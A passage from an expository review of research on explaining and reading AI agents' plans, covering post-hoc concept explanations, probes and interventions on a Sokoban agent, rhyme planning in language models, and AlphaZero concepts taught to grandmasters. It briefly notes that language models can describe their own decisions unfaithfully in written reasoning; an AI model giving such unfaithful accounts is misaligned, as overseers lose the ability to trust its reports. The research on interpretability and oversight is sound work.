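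The real program adjusts the network's parameters until the choice changes. It bases the adjustment on only the few most important estimates, so the explanation doesn't depend on changes it leaves out. An engineer can also use the adjustment to correct the robot. In simulated buildings based on real floor plans, Stein's robots had 9.1% lower average travel costs than a planner without learning, and 12.7% lower after such corrections.

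These explanations refer to numbers that determine the choice, whereas the concepts in State2Explanation don't determine it. But they don't explain the estimates themselves. For example, they can't show why hallway A seemed 80% likely to lead to the goal, because that estimate is computed inside an image network. Stein's approach also requires finding a few readable quantities that are enough to make good decisions, which is much easier for choosing between hallways than for playing an Atari game from pixels.

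### The risk of confirming what the user believes

Sreedharan and Kambhampati argue for fitting explanations afterwards, because an agent that must reason in a person's vocabulary can do no better than that vocabulary allows. If only the explanations use that vocabulary, the agent can reason in whatever representation works best, and users can add concepts later without retraining it. They also distinguish between explaining why one plan is better than another and explaining how the agent reached its decision. A model fitted afterwards suits the first purpose because it can show, for example, that walking into the skull is fatal, which is true regardless of how the agent decided to jump.

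Users may mistake the first kind of explanation for the second. They also supply the concepts, so the explanation can only use ideas they already had. *Bridging the Gap* acknowledges that this makes it easy to produce explanations that feed the user's confirmation bias. Suppose a user is convinced that the lamp matters and offers no other concept. If the lamp is on in 90% of states, there is a 35% chance that it is on in all of the first ten states where the door opens. In that case, the program would have no reason to ask for more concepts, and its confidence in the lamp would be 0.74.

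The researchers reply that the program should withhold any explanation whose confidence is below a threshold. This helps, but in their tests a threshold of 0.75, just high enough to block the lamp explanation, would also have blocked three of the four correct explanations in Montezuma's Revenge. More sampling is a better remedy, because the program will eventually see the door open with the lamp off. That requires a simulator in which the program can try the action as often as it needs.

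The confidence score also measures only whether the explanation matches the agent's model of the task. The researchers assume that the agent reasons correctly from that model. They concede that if it doesn't, the explanation could lead people to trust the agent too much, and that someone would need to test separately whether its behaviour follows the stated rules. For example, an agent might jump over the skull out of habit, even on a later screen where touching it is harmless. The explanation "touching the skull is fatal" would be correct on the first screen but would not predict the jump on the later one.

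### Relaying a planner's explanations in conversation

Most people don't phrase their questions as foils or read answers in formal notation. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) use a language model to translate users' questions for a planner and the planner's answers back into ordinary language. The reasons come from the planner, so the language model doesn't have to explain its own decisions, which it can do unfaithfully in written plans and reasoning.

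Their planner explains conflicts between goals. Suppose a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are at the same time. The planner finds each smallest set of goals that cannot all be met, which here is dinner and the match. It also finds each smallest set of goals that the parent could drop to make the rest possible, which here is either dinner or the match. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks "How can I find time to cook dinner?", the language model identifies the type of question and the goal, and the planner returns the match as the goal to drop. The language model then replies that the parent would have to cancel the match.

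In the user study, 131 people had 15 minutes to choose among 19 family activities worth different numbers of points. There were 224 conflicts, and the best possible score was 27. One group could chat with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, while the other picked questions from a menu and got answers in fixed wording.

| Measure | Chat | Menu |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Average best score | 20.8 | 20.5 |
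| Participants who reached 27 | 10 | 9 |
| Average questions asked | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The chat group gave significantly higher ratings on both questions about the explanations' helpfulness, but their scores were not significantly better. They asked half as many questions as the menu group, although the planner answered more queries for them because one chat question could cover many goals. Within the chat group, people who asked more questions also scored higher (a correlation of 0.33), while the menu group showed no such link. The researchers take this as a sign that the chat helps people who use it actively, but more motivated participants may have both asked more and tried harder.

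The language model had suggested 61.7% of the questions that the chat group asked. The researchers had added suggestions after a pilot study in which people struggled to think of questions. In a sample of 100 questions, the model correctly identified both the type and the goals of 91. In most of its mistakes, it either asked for clarification unnecessarily or answered without consulting the planner when it should have consulted it.

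The researchers did not measure whether the model's replies matched the planner's answers. When there are many conflicts, the model has to select and summarise, so it could leave out a goal that the person would also have to drop. The higher ratings don't rule this out, because a fluent but incomplete reply can still seem helpful. A program could check some replies by extracting the goals they list for dropping, removing those from the person's list and running the planner again.

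## Finding plans inside networks trained without concepts

A separate program that explains an agent's choice can misdescribe how the agent decided, even if it is right about the task. Reading the agent's own network might avoid this. If an agent trained only for reward represents its plan in terms that people understand, engineers could read the plan directly and would have less need to build a layer of named concepts into the network. Researchers have found such a plan in an agent that plays a puzzle game, and simpler forms of planning in language models. They have also found concepts in a chess program that seem to be new even to world champions.

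### Probes and interventions

A network's activations are the numbers it computes when processing an input. Linear probes, like those used to find block positions in LeWorldModel's latent states, can read concepts from these numbers. Researchers train a probe after the network has been trained, without changing the network. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, and a sum above zero means yes.

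Suppose an agent on the key-and-door grid has just two activations, 0.2 and 0.6, and the probe for "door open" has weights of 2 and −1. The weighted sum is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is negative, so the probe classifies the door as shut. This shows at most that the information is present. To find out whether the agent uses it, researchers add the probe's weights to the activations, which gives 2.2 and −0.4. The sum is now 4.8, so the probe classifies the door as open. Adding the weights always raises the sum, so the new classification proves nothing about the agent. But if the agent then sets off for the goal while the door is still shut, the activations that the probe reads do influence its choice.

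### A Sokoban agent trained only for reward

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to an agent that plays Sokoban. In this version, the agent must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. The agent is model-free, meaning it has no built-in world model or search algorithm. Its network has three layers, each with a vector of 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network updates these vectors three times before each move. After 250 million training steps, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels.

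Agents of this type solve more levels if researchers make them stand still for the first few steps. This suggests that they use the extra time to plan, but learned habits might produce the same behaviour. Bush and colleagues therefore count an agent as planning only if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses the result in choosing what to do.

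They guessed that the agent would plan with two concepts for each square:

- whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction next time
- whether the agent will push a box off the square again and, if so, in which direction next time

Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The values for all 64 squares form a map of arrows showing where the agent will walk and where the boxes will go.

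These concepts depend on the agent's future behaviour, unlike "door open". The correct value for a square can differ between two agents facing the same board, and nobody can label it until the game is over. Bush and colleagues argue that a definition based only on the current state is too narrow for an agent whose actions shape the states it will meet. A planner has to predict its own behaviour and its effects, so they expected a planning agent to represent such predictions. A concept such as "box beside a target" could show that the agent recognises the position, but not what it is going to do.

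This choice also allows a program to label positions without human help, by recording what the agent does and filling in the values afterwards. Playing 3,000 games produced about 106,600 labelled positions. However, the correct values change whenever the agent's behaviour does, so the researchers had to train new probes for each stage of training they examined.

### How accurately the probes read the plan

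The agent pushes boxes off only a few squares, so a probe that always predicted "never" would be right about nine times in ten. Bush and colleagues therefore scored the probes by F1, averaged over the five values. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the board instead of the activations. The table gives the averages for the network's second layer.

| Concept | Squares the probe sees | F1 from activations | F1 from the board |
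|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's direction | 1 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's direction | 3 × 3 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Box's direction | 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box's direction | 3 × 3 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The single-square baseline is easy to beat, since its linear probe receives only what is on that square of the board. Comparing the rows is more informative, because including the neighbouring squares doubles the baseline's score but hardly helps the probe on the activations. The network therefore seems to keep the plan for each square in that square's own vector.

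The researchers also tested the alternative that the agent stores a list of its next moves. Probes for the action it would take one to ten steps later did only slightly better than their baseline, although they had 64 times as many weights. A person can therefore tell from the plan which target each box is heading for, but often not which route the agent will follow first. A bilevel planner's abstract plan, by contrast, lists its operators in order.

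### Extra time and altered plans

Standing still for five steps gives the network 15 more updates before it moves. Across 1,000 games, the maps became more accurate during these updates. Bush and colleagues also saw routes on the maps grow forward from boxes, backward from targets, and in several parts of the board at once, which resembles bidirectional search.

In one handmade level, the first map showed a box taking the shortest route down a corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box and its target. Within a few updates, the map showed a longer route that worked. Such examples are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but the researchers selected them. The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence, because it could also occur if the network only needed time to pass information across the board.

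The interventions test whether the agent follows the map. The researchers designed some levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and others in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the correct direction to the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. Each percentage covers 200 levels and is averaged over five probes.

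| What the researchers altered | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar size worked about 30% of the time in most cases, so disturbing the network is sometimes enough to send the agent the long way. The probes' vectors worked much more often, and the maps changed to show the new route. In another set of levels, which the agent could solve only with extra thinking time, adding the right vectors let it succeed without that time, which is harder to explain as disruption.

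The case for a built-in concept layer is weak for this agent, because people can read most of its plan and often change it even though it was trained without one. But the researchers had advantages they may not have with other agents. The network's layout matched the board, so they knew where to look for each square's plan, and the agent received the contents of every square as symbols instead of pixels. They found preliminary evidence of planning in a more common type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

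The map also often has missing or wrong arrows, and a person can't tell whether the agent's plan is unfinished or the probe has misread it.

### Words that a language model chooses in advance

Language models write one token at a time, but a rhyme is easier to reach if the writer picks it before starting the line. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, picks rhymes in advance. They built an approximate copy of the network from 30 million features, each of which tends to be active for one recognisable thing, such as a particular word. They traced how the features affect one another, then tested the results by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

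Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead.

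In 25 other poems, Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its next line with the inserted word 70% of the time. For instance, after a line about the moon's gentle light, the model originally wrote a line ending in "night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The intervention worked only at the line break. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their copy of the model lacks the relevant features.

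Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned these observations into a definition: a model plans if an internal representation of a future word causes it to write both that word and a context that leads up to it. Predicting the word from the activations isn't enough to show planning. For example, a probe could predict the later output of a program that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though the program doesn't plan.

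One study tested Qwen-3 models of five sizes on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" reliably. Suppressing its features for the planned word made it worse at choosing "an", and strengthening those features where a model had failed often corrected the mistake. When completing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom chose the words before it to lead up to it.

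Planning a word involves a goal and one or two steps of preparation, much less than planning a route for four boxes. Some 2026 studies look for plans in language models that act as agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained probes to predict the next actions of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from its activations. The best probe predicted the next action correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy fell for longer sequences of actions but stayed above chance for short ones. For sequences of five or more actions, activations from before the model's written reasoning were more informative than those from after it, so the model may start with a rough plan and then focus on the next move.

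This probe had two layers, so it could compute more of the prediction itself than a linear probe can. The result shows that the activations help predict the agent's actions, but not that the agent uses a plan. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) adds interventions, but only on single decisions. It looks for a signal, present before the written reasoning begins, that an agent has decided to use a tool, then suppresses or inserts that signal to see how the reasoning changes.

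### What a probe can miss

A network can contain information that it doesn't use. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested this in rhyming couplets by replacing activations at the line break with activations from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme of the next line in Gemma-3-27B but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although probes could read information about the coming rhyme. In those two models, the replacement changed the rhyme only when it was made at the last word of the first line.

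Similarly, in the Sokoban study, probes could read the box routes in layers 6 to 8 of a nine-layer agent. The probes were slightly more accurate in layer 8 than in layer 6, but altering the routes worked much better in layer 6. An engineer who chose the layer with the most accurate probe would have picked the wrong layer for correcting the agent.

A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because the signal may have no influence or the researchers may have altered the wrong part of it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* describes a readout that estimates how committed a model is to its next action. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the model's actual commitment, but a baseline that used only the length of the reasoning reached 0.64, so much of the signal may reflect how far the reasoning has progressed. The researchers also tried to control the action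 through the same activations, but the paper notes that they altered only particular layers and directions, and that no direction is known to steer this model.

The larger limitation is that a probe can find only the concepts that somebody thought to test. Bush and colleagues guessed two concepts that worked and one that didn't. If the Sokoban agent also tracked something that nobody had a word for, their maps would not show it. A concept bottleneck's vocabulary can also be incomplete, but its designers at least know which scores the decision depends on. Even when a linear probe fails to find a concept, the network may still encode it in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

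Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or the same human concepts in a form that is harder to read.

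### Concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, which makes it a good place to look for unfamiliar concepts. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many human chess concepts in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched it for concepts that people don't have.

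Their method needs no labels. AlphaZero searches a tree of possible moves, so for each position the researchers could compare the line of play it chose with one it rejected. They looked for a vector that gives the activations along the chosen line a higher total than those along the rejected line at every step, while using as few activations as possible. Such a vector represents something the plan increases. Reversing the comparison finds things the plan avoids. To favour advanced ideas, they used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves.

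Most of the vectors were of no use, so the researchers filtered them in two ways:

1. **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.
2. **Novelty.** They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the vector better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

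Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. The teachability test included a control, in which the student network trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games and improved much less. The novelty test is less conclusive because it only compares games, and a grandmaster might know an idea but rarely get the chance to play it.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, different for each player. They first solved puzzles in which the best move depended on one of these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

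| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, for which Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That seems too low, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least 0.32 by the usual formula. The evidence for a gain is therefore weaker than Schut and colleagues suggest.

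The human study also had no control like the one for the student network. The grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general, and a group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles might have improved as much. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think that players at this level already look for such moves. They call the study a proof of concept.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, which provoked a pawn advance that weakened the opponent's king, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness made it worthwhile to give up the queen for two less valuable pieces several moves later. The player who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

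### Do human concepts limit an agent?

The chess study partly supports Sreedharan and Kambhampati's argument that having to reason in a person's vocabulary would limit an agent. World champions missed three-quarters of AlphaZero's moves at first, and the extracted concepts helped a weaker network improve, so there are useful distinctions that expert players don't normally make.

But Schut and colleagues never restricted AlphaZero to human concepts, so they didn't measure how much weaker that would make it. The history of chess programs suggests that an agent with a human vocabulary can exceed human performance. Schut and colleagues point out that early engines relied on human knowledge and still became superhuman, because they could examine far more variations than a person can. A limited vocabulary matters most when the agent can't make up for it by searching further. For example, a longer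 search wouldn't help the cleaning robot that could not distinguish carpet from tile.

The grandmasters' gains make it plausible that people can learn the missing concepts and add them to the list. But the study chose concepts that were easy to teach to another network and tested them on some of the best players in the world, and five of the 13 still brought no improvement. A driver or hospital manager who has to read an agent's plans is unlikely to have that much expertise or time.

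People can learn to find better moves without gaining a concept that can go into a readable plan. The grandmasters learned from examples, and the vectors came without names. Schut and colleagues could describe the bishop concept only roughly, as a way of using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive aims, and they admit that it isn't clear exactly what its puzzles have in common. To use the concept in an operator, people would have to agree on which positions it is true in. The researchers could test this by asking the grandmasters to sort new positions by concept and comparing their answers with the vector's classifications.
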